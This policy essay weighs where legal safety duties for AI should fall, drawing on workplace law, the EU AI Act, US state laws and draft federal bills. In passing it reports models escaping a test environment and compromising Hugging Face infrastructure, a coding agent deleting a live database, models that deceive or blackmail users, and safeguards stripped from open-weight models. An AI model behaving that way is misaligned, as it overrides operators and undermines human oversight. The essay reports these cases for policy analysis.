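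The bill would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. It would void contract terms that make a customer reimburse the developer for liability under the bill, much as Australian workplace law forbids a builder to sign away its duty. The developer would have to keep its test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If it couldn't produce them, a court could draw the conclusion least favourable to it. In practice this would resemble the British rule that the duty-holder must prove it could not reasonably have done more.

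The bill is a compensation law, though, and gives regulators no power to step in early. Distributors and deployers whose conduct helped cause the harm would be jointly and severally liable with the developer, so the victim could recover the whole sum from any of them. The firms would then divide the cost according to their contributions, including how much each knew about the model's risks. The institute has also drafted a separate bill on strict liability.

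### An Australian survey of the gaps

In August 2025 an Australian charity published the *AI Legislation Stress Test*, a survey of 64 experts on whether government measures could cope with general-purpose AI. The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, had recommended a pause on mandatory rules until someone had worked out which risks existing regulators could not handle. The survey was an attempt at that analysis. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), the charity's submission to a government consultation on cybersecurity, gives the results for five threats:

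| Threat | Current measures inadequate | Likely to cause at least moderate harm within five years | Harm would be significant or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents: an AI agent tries to do what the user wants and fails harmfully | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised agent actions: an agent pursues some other goal or exceeds its authority | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Open-weight misuse: someone strips the safeguards from a model they have downloaded | 86% | 52% | 67% |
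| Access to dangerous capabilities: a model helps people mount cyberattacks or build weapons | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control: an AI system escapes human control | 93% | 18% | 74% |

Each figure is the share of experts who gave that answer. "Likely" meant a chance of at least 55%. Moderate harm started at about nine deaths or A$20 million of economic damage, and significant harm at 41 deaths or A$200 million. The charity borrowed this method from the British government's national risk assessment, which rates floods and pandemics.

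The press release, Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), describes the 64 as experts in AI and public policy from top universities, law firms and AI labs. Neither it nor the charity's article about the survey, The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), explains how the charity recruited them. Good Ancestors campaigns for an Australian AI Act, and people who agree to rate AI catastrophes for such a group are probably more worried than their colleagues. The percentages are best read as the views of people who already take the subject seriously. They also predate Australia's new online safety law, but that law does little about weapons or loss of control.

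The survey asked whether government measures were adequate, not who should hold a duty. The lead author, Greg Sadler, made the argument about the duty in the press release. He said that effective regulation has to match each risk to whoever can best manage it, and that some risks come from "black boxes" that Australian businesses can do little about. Making those businesses responsible, he said, would be like telling drivers to "install their own airbags and crumple zones".

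The airbag comparison fits some of the five threats better than others. If a developer loses control of a system in its own laboratory, no customer can help. A model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen comes from its training, and customers can't remove it. The comparison is weaker for unreliable agents, which most of the experts thought likely to cause harm, because their safety also depends on how customers use them. In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database, and someone at the company had presumably given it the access it needed to do that.

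### A duty on the company, whatever it builds

Lawmakers who want to bind developers also have to decide what brings a developer under the law. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) compare three possible triggers: the model, its use, and the company that builds it. They argue for regulating the company and suggest, as an illustration, a threshold of $1 billion a year spent on advanced AI research and development.

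Their objection to regulating uses is close to Sadler's. Dangerous tendencies, such as a willingness to deceive, enter a model during training, and its users can rarely detect them. Some users may also be victims, and a rule for users makes little sense as protection against a system that blackmails them.

Rules on how AI is used can also place a heavy burden on firms across the economy. HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025, would have required many firms to write risk plans and impact assessments when they used AI in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out that a business advertising a vacancy on social media might plausibly have needed both, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Even expert AI researchers would have found it hard to answer the technical questions in those assessments, and a personnel department would have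 found it harder.

Regulating models puts the burden on developers, but it misses dangers that do not come from any particular model. A thief might steal a valuable algorithm from a badly guarded laboratory, or a new employee might sabotage the systems that monitor for accidents. A company might also use a powerful model internally without selling it. These risks are no longer hypothetical. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face.

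Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous through something its maker does next. They supervise banks as institutions because a bank's products depend on how the bank behaves every day. A developer that can change its model overnight for hundreds of millions of people looks more like a bank.

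British workplace law already takes this approach. Section 3 covers how an employer conducts its whole undertaking, which is why Octel was held responsible for a contractor's work on its tank. A similar duty on a developer could cover training, testing, security and internal use, and nobody would have to decide whether an update counted as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan present a range of possible requirements, from publishing information to supervision as close as that of nuclear power stations, but they don't recommend a general duty or take a position on which option is best.

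### Attempts to write the duty into American law

California nearly imposed a duty on frontier developers in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill from state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and take "reasonable care" to avoid critical harms, which meant mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to such a harm.

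SB 1047's duty was much weaker than the British one. It required reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, which roughly means taking the precautions that a sensible firm would think worth their cost. The British duty requires precautions unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. SB 1047 also covered only catastrophic harms, so a developer would not have been liable under it if its model had doubled the dose in a hospital's letters.

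Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of where people used them, when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. That month OpenAI released o1, a model that did better by reasoning for longer before it answered, and o1-mini, a smaller version that outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding. This gave some support to Newsom's point about size. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, and they took this as a reason to set the threshold by company.

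*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the strictest state bills on frontier models failed while more moderate ones became law. California's later law, SB 53, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

The idea of a duty returned at federal level in September 2026, when Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI developers. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

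Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) led the talks. By mid-September they had published no text and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

A power to demand proof, like SB 1047's safety plans, would make a developer account for its precautions before anything went wrong. The power to block a release resembles a British inspector's prohibition notice. But the Senate duty, like California's, covered only catastrophic risks, and the draft would also have overridden state AI laws. If the final version removed state rules on everyday harms without replacing them, it would leave more harms with no one responsible for them, contrary to its aim of assigning responsibility to one party.

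Congress had not enacted the duty by the end of November. On 19 November, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office announced a separate House effort by two Democrats and a Republican, which was still an outline (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Eleven days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) called for a duty that would protect fewer people but cover much more common harms. It urged Congress to make chatbot companies prevent and mitigate reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, test their chatbots for these harms, and publish the results. Its immediate example was Character.AI, a companion chatbot company that filed for bankruptcy in October amid claims that its products had contributed to several teenagers' suicides. No federal law had specifically required the company to test for such dangers.

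The bankruptcy is a good argument for a preventive duty. Families who sue an insolvent company compete with its other creditors, and any money they recover comes too late to protect their children. An inspector who can order changes to a chatbot doesn't depend on the company's solvency in the same way.

Character.AI both developed its technology and ran the service, so it was fairly easy to say who was responsible. Many other chatbot apps run on someone else's model. Americans for Responsible Innovation would bind both developers and deployers, so its proposal only partly supports placing the duty on the frontier developer alone.

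### Whether only the largest firms could bear it

A common objection to developer duties is that only the richest companies could afford the testing, lawyers and record-keeping, so the duty would protect them from competition. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold partly addresses this. A start-up spending $20 million a year would fall well below it, and they expected frontier regulation to cover only five to ten American firms. The small number would also help government, because its few experts on frontier AI could get to know ten companies far better than ten thousand. A developer might split itself into smaller companies to stay under the threshold, but courts and regulators already disregard such arrangements in banking and bankruptcy.

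Without a threshold, the duty itself would do little to spare small developers. Under the HSE's guidance, a British firm cannot justify leaving out a precaution on the grounds that it cannot afford it. EGS, the electrical firm in the gate case, owed the same kind of duty as a much larger contractor.

However, dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, which a threshold would not cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those models. Open-weight models make this worse, because a small firm or a single person can download one and remove its safeguards. Good Ancestors cites 2025 research in which models obeyed fewer than about 5% of dangerous requests as released and about 95% after the researchers removed the safeguards. A duty on large developers could make them think harder before publishing a model, but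 it would not cover a smaller developer that published one almost as capable.

### Whether developers can foresee what people will do

The harder objection is that a general-purpose model has too many uses for its maker to anticipate. A car manufacturer knows that its customers will drive on roads, but a frontier developer's customers might use the same model to mark essays, run a warehouse or advise a divorcing couple. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that legislators can't list all the risky uses of AI in advance, and it's reasonable to ask why developers would do much better.

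One reply is that a developer need only foresee the kinds of harm a fault could lead to, not each use of its model. Any large developer now knows that people will ask its model about their medication and that some will try to get around its safeguards. Lawmakers could also copy section 6's exception for unforeseeable risks.

Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, someone who altered a developer's model would become its manufacturer if the developer proved that the alteration was substantial, was not reasonably foreseeable and caused the harm. Substantial alterations would not include ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on a customer's own data, or any change that the developer should have known its release would make possible. A company that published an open-weight model could therefore hardly shift liability to people who removed its safeguards, because such removal has become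 so predictable.

The bill is harsher on unexpected behaviour by the model itself. A harmful output would count as the model's product even if no one had foreseen it. That might suit a compensation law, where the question is who should bear a loss that has already happened, but it would be an odd basis for a criminal offence, since a developer can't take precautions against something nobody could have known about.

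Developers can also foresee more harms after release. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can study how people use it, and customers' reports will reveal uses it did not anticipate. The duty could take account of this knowledge, as section 6 does by requiring updated safety information. A developer might then be excused for the first accident of a new kind but would have very little excuse after several more.

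These replies are strongest when the fault lies in the model and many customers share it. They are much weaker for the hospital triage agent, where the new version of the model was better on average but asked fewer questions. The developer had no reason to regard that as a fault, and most of its customers probably liked the shorter conversations. To discover the danger, it would have had to test the update in an emergency department. It would also have had to test it in warehouses, schools and law firms to find faults that might affect only a few customers in each, and it would then no longer be the cheapest cost avoider.

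## The case for placing the duty on deployers and users

Lawmakers might place the main duty on deployers and users because they know the setting in which an AI system will be used. An emergency department, for example, would have needed to test its triage agent only in its own waiting room. Its nurses see the patients the agent ranks, so they are well placed to notice when it stops asking about nausea, and they can take it off the tablets that afternoon. The software firm knew its agent was going into a hospital and could have tried each new version on past emergency cases before switching over.

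Much of the danger also comes from how deployers and users choose to use a model. The same mistake by the same model might take a law firm an hour of rereading to fix but kill a hospital patient. One hospital might let an agent's ranking of patients overrule its nurses, while another treats the ranking as a suggestion. A hospital also benefits from the shorter queues, and if the developer carried the whole duty, the hospital would have less reason to pay a nurse to check the agent's work.

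### Howard's argument about general-purpose tools

Jeremy Howard runs the AI research company Answer.AI and co-wrote the paper behind the training method that today's language models use. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), his submission on the California bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed, he wrote that a model's creator "can not ensure" that nobody ever uses it for harm, any more than the maker of a web browser, calculator or word processor can. If the law made developers liable for misuse, he argued, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to make these tools. He wanted lawmakers to regulate risky uses instead, in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

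He gave the technical side of the argument two months later in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024). A trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a short program that does arithmetic with them. Releasing a model means giving other people the weights and program, while deploying it means running a system that uses them. Howard argued that a release does no direct harm, because the weights do nothing until somebody feeds them inputs and lets the outputs influence something.

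His best evidence was how easily other people can change a model after its release. When a researcher tested Qwen 2, a Chinese open-weight model, its answers claimed that Taiwan had never been a country and that the detention camps in Xinjiang were a lie. A version that other developers had fine-tuned for about 0.03% of the original training time produced answers that called Taiwan a sovereign state with a disputed status and described the mass detention of Uyghurs. The sponsor of SB 1047 had proposed releasing the original developer from liability only if someone fine-tuned its model with more than 25% of the original computation. Under that rule, Qwen's developer would have been responsible for answers it had trained the model not to give.

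Howard concluded that nobody can certify a model as safe, but a deployer can make a system safer with human oversight, an appeals process and automatic checks on inputs and outputs. A law that demanded proof of safety before release would effectively ban the most powerful open-weight models. *Blenders Versus Bombs*, another argument against SB 1047, also called for regulating applications rather than technology. In his veto message, quoted in Strange Loop Canon's *AI bill vetoed, what's next*, Newsom objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting.

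The argument works against a law that makes developers guarantee the behaviour of everyone who uses their models. But a general safety duty requires only what is reasonably practicable. The maker of a word processor can't reasonably prevent people from writing blackmail notes with it, so the duty would not require it to. However, a developer that runs its model on its own computers can refuse some requests and cut off some customers with little effort. The fact that harm begins with deployment does not mean that only deployers should take precautions. A lathe hurts nobody until someone switches it on, but section 6 of the British Act still binds its maker.

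Howard's definition of deployment also covers much of the developers' own work. It includes ChatGPT, OpenAI's sale of model access to other firms, systems that a company runs only internally, and even a model in training if the company has connected it to outside systems. A law using his definition would probably have covered the OpenAI models that escaped a test environment in July 2026. The main activity he would exempt is publishing open-weight models.

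A duty on users has a serious gap because it only works on people who intend to comply. A hospital will write a risk assessment if the law requires one, but someone who downloads a model to write malware won't. Howard accepted that others can always remove the safeguards from open-source software, and that regulation can define illegal behaviour but can't control what people do. The criminal law already covers the malware writer, but it doesn't settle whether the company that published the model should have made the crime harder to commit.

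### How Britain's regulator treats AI at work

Britain already holds users responsible in the workplace. HSE says in a December 2025 statement of its approach that the 1974 Act covers AI like any other technology. An employer must assess the risks of any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, including the risk of a cyberattack, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. An employer with an AI-guided robot arm in its factory, for example, would have to ask whether the arm could strike someone and whether an intruder on the network could take control of it. HSE wants AI risk to become familiar enough that firms manage it like any other risk.

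HSE describes the central principle of safety law as "those who create risks are best placed to manage and control" them. This works well for a firm that digs a trench but is much less helpful when a hospital buys a triage agent. The developer trained a model that is sometimes confidently wrong, the software firm gave that model power over a queue, and the hospital put sick people in the queue. All three helped create the risk, and the principle doesn't determine whose contribution counts.

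In practice the 1974 Act binds whoever runs the undertaking, whether or not they created the risk in any ordinary sense, and *Octel* prevents an employer from passing that duty to a supplier. HSE also regulates AI in the design, manufacture and supply of machinery and other products for the workplace. The maker of a robot arm can therefore expect questions from HSE, but it is less clear that the developer of a language model sold over the internet can.

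### The New South Wales law on digital work systems

In February 2026, New South Wales became the first Australian state to explicitly include AI in its workplace safety law, through the Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act. The Act defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". It makes no exception for simple tools, so a spreadsheet that sorts shifts automatically would probably count.

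*NSW amends WHS Act* (Giles and Farry, 2026) describes the two main changes. The general duty on businesses now expressly includes ensuring, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. A new section 21A applies the same standard to systems that allocate work, and requires the business to consider whether the allocation creates a risk of excessive workloads, unreasonable performance metrics, excessive surveillance or unlawful discrimination.

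Suppose a warehouse in Sydney rents software that gives each worker the next item to fetch and scores workers by items per hour. The warehouse could do a lot about all four risks, but it would also need some answers from the software firm:

| Risk | What the warehouse could do itself | What it would need to ask the software firm |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive workloads | Lower the target rate, add staff and fix the breaks | How does the software estimate the time each task takes? |
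| Unreasonable metrics | Stop using the score to decide who gets shifts | Does the score allow for heavy items and long walks? |
| Excessive surveillance | Turn off location tracking during breaks | What data do the scanners collect, and who keeps it? |
| Unlawful discrimination | Compare the work and scores of older and younger workers | What past data did the firm use to train the system? |

A duty on users best suits cases like this one, because most of the harm in this warehouse would come from settings that its managers choose and could change without understanding the software. The state's safety minister, Sophie Cotsis, said that when a business delegates tasks to a harmful algorithm, "managers are responsible for the human impact". The law firm Holding Redlich advises that the business remains responsible even if an "upstream" algorithm allocates the work.

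The additions protect only workers. If a triage agent misjudged a patient, the patient would have to rely on the older general duty to other people, which the Act leaves in place. Giles and Farry think safety law has always covered AI as a hazard, and that the main practical effect will be closer attention from inspectors and unions.

The new duties have been slow to take effect. The Act received assent on 18 February, but at first this brought into force only the provisions that let the regulator prepare guidelines on union inspections. According to SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, the rest will start on a date set by the government, at least a month after those guidelines are published. The law firm Holding Redlich thinks the duties could start sooner because only the inspection power has to wait for the guidelines. In mid-2026 another firm, HSF Kramer,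 was still calling the changes "impending".

### What employers and unions objected to

Business NSW, the state's main employers' group, campaigned against the bill. Its press release, *HEAVY‑HANDED AI RULES SET TO SLUG NSW BUSINESS* (2026), warned that the bill would place a heavy regulatory load on hundreds of thousands of businesses and break with nationally consistent safety law. The group objected most strongly to the powers given to unions. Under the Act, a union official who holds an entry permit and suspects a breach can require a business to give reasonable help in inspecting a digital work system. Business NSW wanted only the regulator's inspectors to have that power.

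After the vote, Greenwood (2026), in *New Digital Work Systems Laws*, gave a more specific example for the same group. Some builders run their whole business through one software portal, so an official who opens it to see how the builder allocates work might also see the builder's margin on wages, or that an expensive concrete pour is due the next morning. A union in a dispute could presumably use the timing of the pour. Greenwood also wanted the guidelines to define terms such as "excessive" workloads. Parliament met some of these concerns with late amendments that require officials to give at least 48 hours' notice and follow the regulator's guidelines.

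The unions mostly welcomed the law. In OHS Reps' *NSW PASSES DIGITAL WORK SYSTEMS ACT 2026*, Mark Morey of Unions NSW called it a "breakthrough" and said that businesses using these tools responsibly had nothing to fear. The unions' complaints are that protections elsewhere are too weak and too rarely enforced. Safe Work Australia's *Best Practice Review of the model Work Health and Safety laws* (2026), a consultation summary by the national body that maintains those laws, reports that some unions wanted the duties changed to deal with digital labour platforms. Unions also complained that regulators prosecute only a limited range of offences. When the final review appeared in October, the ACTU, the national union federation, argued in *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026) that unions should be able to take employers to court when a regulator won't.

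Neither side said much about the software firms and developers. Yet Cotsis's examples of what officials could inspect included code, algorithms, data logs and audit trails, according to Mondaq's *Use of AI and automation in the workplace to be regulated*. A warehouse that rents its software has some of the logs and probably none of the code. If the software runs on a developer's model, even the software firm can't show an official how that model works.

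### What a buyer can do about a model it can't inspect

Users know the setting, but their main difficulty is that they often can't inspect or alter the model. HSF Kramer asks how a company director can verify a fatigue-monitoring AI system that traditional methods may not be able to audit, and how far a business may rely on its supplier's expertise.

Supporters of a duty on users can reply that buyers have other means of control. A buyer can ask for test results before it signs, choose a different supplier, or decide not to use AI for the task. Safe Work Australia already recommends some of this. Its suggestions include choosing rostering software that warns when a shift pattern is likely to cause fatigue, and arranging human oversight and audits. If thousands of buyers had a legal reason to ask the same questions, a software firm without answers would lose sales and would press its AI developer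 for the information, so the duty could affect even developers that inspectors had never visited.

This reply is strong for large buyers. A state health department that buys for a hundred hospitals can insist on a trial with its own patient records and a contract that requires notice of every model change, but a clinic with four doctors gets the standard terms. The clinic could switch suppliers, but competing products may run on the same frontier model and share its faults. It also can't tell thorough test results from flattering ones.

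Even the smallest clinic can refuse to use an AI system, but refusing protects patients only from dangers the clinic suspects. The duty can also push deployers to use AI. HSF Kramer points out that as AI safety tools become common, "reasonably practicable" may come to require them. After a serious shuttle car accident in a coal mine, Queensland's mining safety regulator asked mine managers to evaluate additional controls, particularly AI or infrared cameras. A mine that declined to use AI might then have to justify the decision.

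Updates are harder still. Safe Work Australia tells businesses to review their precautions before a change that is likely to bring new risks, such as a software update. The hospital with the triage agent could ask for notice of new versions in its contract with the software firm, but the firm would need the same promise from the developer. If either refused, a duty on the hospital alone would give it no legal right to be told.

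Australian law already deals with part of this problem by also binding the supplier. In guidance from July 2026, Safe Work Australia says designers of AI for the workplace must make it safe, so far as is reasonably practicable, and tell the businesses that use it about the hazards they have found and the precautions needed. This information helps those businesses meet their own duties, according to the guidance, but a hospital would still have to act on the warnings.

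## The case for specific rules or strict liability instead

Whoever in the supply chain holds a general duty has to work out what it requires. Critics propose two ways to avoid this. Lawmakers could specify what each firm must do, so that a hospital or developer can tell from the law whether it complies. Or they could say little about precautions and make firms pay for the harm they cause. Supporters of specific rules can cite EGS, the small electrical firm that was prosecuted even though it followed the custom of its trade, while supporters of liability can point out that Octel's conviction did not compensate Mr Cuthbert for his burns.

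### Principles and rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies an old debate about legal drafting to frontier AI. A regulator could tell developers that their systems "should be safe and secure", a principle much like the British duty. Or it could make them test each model for dangerous capabilities under a particular protocol, which is a rule. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which precautions work.

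Certainty about what the law requires matters a great deal when a breach is a crime. A British firm that has to prove it could not reasonably have done more can fairly ask to know beforehand what the law expects of it. Specific rules also help a regulator with a small staff, because an inspector can quickly check whether a developer ran a required test. Showing that a developer's testing was not good enough could take weeks of expert evidence, and the developer can probably hire better experts than the regulator can.

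The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that a rule costs more to write than a general standard, because somebody has to study the problem first, but costs less to apply, because firms don't each have to work out what it means. Rules therefore make most sense when the same situation comes up often. If a model confuses milligrams with micrograms at 4,000 clinics, a rule that every clinic must check doses against the prescription would save 4,000 consultations with lawyers. Rules make less sense for frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them and the dangers change with every model.

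Schuett and colleagues reach a similar view of frontier developers. They would start with high-level principles and a few rules, have regulators and third parties closely monitor developers' compliance, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. Over time the law would become more rule-based. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are new. They also assume that developers are best placed to improve those practices and can handle regulatory uncertainty, but have incentives that differ from the public interest. Regulators, in their view, have limited expertise and information, and can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They accept that anyone who disputes these assumptions might prefer more rules.

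The last assumption fails for most of the supply chain. A clinic with four doctors can't handle much regulatory uncertainty, so this argument for principles at the top of the chain gives little support to a general duty on everyone in it. British law partly addresses this through HSE's codes of practice, which a small firm can follow instead of working out its own precautions. But the regulator then has to write the codes, which is much the same work as writing rules.

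### The EU's obligations by role

The EU AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to write the obligations down. An annex lists the uses that count as high-risk, among them recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. The triage agent in the earlier example would therefore bring obligations for all three organisations:

- The software firm is the "provider" of the system. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, write technical documentation, design the agent so that people can oversee it, and assess its conformity with the Act before selling it.
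- The hospital must follow the firm's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the agent and keep its logs for at least six months. If the agent seems dangerous, the hospital must stop using it and tell the firm and the authorities.
- The developer is the "provider" of a general-purpose model. It must keep up-to-date documentation for the firms that build on the model. If the model is among the most capable, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

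A hospital manager could print out the relevant articles and work through them, which nobody could do with section 3 of the British Act.

The weakness of these rules is that they cover only the uses on a list. The tool that drafts discharge letters probably isn't on it, unless it counts as a medical device. Yet a letter with twice the right dose of a blood thinner can kill a patient as easily as a bad triage decision. Lawmakers can add uses to the annex, but they usually do so after somebody has noticed the danger. The Robens committee made the same complaint about the Factories Act.

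Detailed rules are also slow. The Act's high-risk obligations were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses, partly because the technical standards that firms were supposed to follow weren't ready. December 2027 is more than six years after the Commission first proposed the Act. The old British regulations took five years on average.

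A firm can become a system's provider by changing what the system is used for. Suppose a hospital buys a general office chatbot and sets it to rank emergency patients. The new purpose makes the chatbot high-risk, and the hospital becomes the provider, with all the software firm's obligations. The same happens to a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of sale can therefore remove that obligation, whereas Australian workplace law gives no effect to terms that sign away a firm's control.

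For general-purpose models, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a firm that modifies a model as the model's new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. This test is clear, but it misses most of the modifications that matter. The developers who reversed Qwen 2's answers about Taiwan and Xinjiang used about 0.03%. Under a duty that follows control, a firm that strips out a model's safeguards would be responsible for doing so, however little computation it used.

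The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It soon began asking developers, reportedly including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, about their safety practices, according to Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, has repeatedly said that the Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, thinks the Commission is enforcing the Act too weakly against companies that do too little to avoid losing control of their models.

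### California, New York and Illinois

American state laws have focused on developers at the top of the supply chain. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its heaviest obligations on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

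New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same revenue threshold. It also requires developers to publish safety frameworks but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

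These obligations are definite, but mostly about paperwork and disclosure. SB 53 doesn't set how safe a model has to be, so a developer can comply by publishing an unambitious framework and following it. British employers must also write a safety policy, but they owe the general duty as well, so a poor policy is no defence. Illinois's audits may reveal that a developer ignores its own framework, but not necessarily that the framework is poor.

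None of the three laws puts any obligation on the software firm or the hospital, and the laws' thresholds for catastrophic harm are far above the harm from a single wrong dose.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 before it became law but said the federal government was better placed to deal with frontier safety. In June 2026 the company urged Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law, the Miami Herald reported. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. A spokesperson said the draft represented the company's published policy framework, according to *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* in Tom's Hardware.

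The draft would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). Outside evaluators would assess the most powerful models every 180 days. A single federal court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. It could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

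The Commerce Department would have to bring the case, and no other agency could suspend a model. Evaluators could take payment from the developers they assessed, as long as it didn't depend on the result, and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

This gives a developer about as much certainty as a safety law can, because the law sets a numerical threshold for the danger and a judge decides whether the government has proved it. Safety advocates objected that the law would almost never stop a model. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a suspension would do to the developer, its users and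 the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. That omission may matter less than it seems, because the court could act only after finding a risk of mass harm.

The objection about evaluators is harder to answer. Evaluators could certify themselves without a licence or an official standard to meet. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering developers the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The Commerce Department would never be able to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July that would license evaluators, though he thinks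 Anthropic's provisions on security and on models escaping control are better.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he defended the blocking power by comparing it to how courts handle urgent dangers at work. Under American workplace law, the government does go to court for an order to stop an imminent danger. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, replied that a judge can grant the order without first notifying the employer, and that frontier AI might do irreversible harm. He wants the government to be able to take a model down before arguing about it.

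The British rule is closer to what he wants. An inspector can serve a prohibition notice without going to court, and the firm can appeal to a tribunal later. The prosecution of the Science Museum over its cooling towers did not depend on an imminent outbreak. Under a test like the one in Anthropic's draft, the museum could legally have done nothing about the towers.

### Paying for harm

In 2024 Anthropic preferred liability to rules. Its letter on SB 1047, quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, recommended "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". The company argued that developers were still working out the best precautions, so the bill should hold them responsible for actual catastrophes instead of prescribing how to prevent them.

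The best argument for liability is that firms usually know more than regulators about their own risks and the cost of reducing them. If they must pay for the harm they cause, they have a reason to use that knowledge without anyone telling them how. The economist Steven Shavell gave this argument a general form in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984).

Strict liability also covers harm that remains after a firm has taken every required precaution. In the earlier example of the model that confuses units, the developer spends $2 million on retraining, and customers still suffer $4 million of harm a year. If a court accepted that the retraining was all a general duty required, the developer would owe nothing further under that duty, and the injured patients would bear the loss unless they could prove that someone had been careless. Under strict liability, the developer would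 pay the $4 million. It would then have a reason to look for a cheaper fix that no regulator had thought of, or to leave the medical market if the model's business there earned less than the harm it caused.

### The strict liability bill

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which also drafted the product liability bill, published a separate model bill on strict liability, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would declare frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that American courts usually reserve for work like blasting, which stays dangerous no matter how carefully people do it. A developer would be liable for catastrophic harm without proof of carelessness or of a defect in the model, and could not argue in its defense that the model had acted on its own or unexpectedly.

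In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary for lawmakers, the Future of Life Institute again relies on developers' exclusive knowledge of their models, which it argues makes proving negligence an impossible burden for victims.

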